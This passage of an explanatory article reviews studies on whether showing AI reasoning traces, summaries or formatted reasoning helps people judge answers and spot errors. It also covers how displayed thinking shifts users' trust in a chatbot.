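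The groups were small, with about 200 judgments each, so a difference of less than about 10 percentage points in overall accuracy could easily be chance. The difference between trace readers and summary readers was within that range. The clearest result is that trace readers accepted more correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

Participants who found an explanation helpful did not necessarily judge answers more accurately. When they rated a raw trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right.

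This experiment by Palod and colleagues does not contradict the developers who protested to Google, because it did not test traces as a debugging aid. Its participants had to judge answers they could not check. A developer debugging a prompt knows what the prompt was supposed to mean and can often test the result, so the trace only has to show where the model departed from that meaning.

People's judgments of reasoning also depend on its format. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented reasoning in six formats to 50 people and inserted errors into some of it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts. But they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, and they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong when it was in the formats they preferred.

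This finding suggests that providers that arrange summaries under neat headings may be giving customers a format they like but that makes errors harder to find. It is not direct evidence about raw traces, because the examples averaged about four steps, while a commercial trace can be thousands of tokens long.

Other experiments suggest that readers overestimate what they learn from visible reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who trusted a model more tended to detect fewer of the errors in its reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), participants had to choose which of four earlier steps had influenced a later one, and the researchers concluded that readers often misunderstand how a model's steps are connected.

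Displayed thinking can also change how people feel about a chatbot. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants discussed their habits and feelings with a chatbot that showed either no thinking or thoughts designed to seem supportive or expert. What the chatbot showed significantly affected how much participants trusted it and how empathetic they found it. A provider that controls the wording of its summaries could therefore make a model seem more trustworthy without improving its answers.
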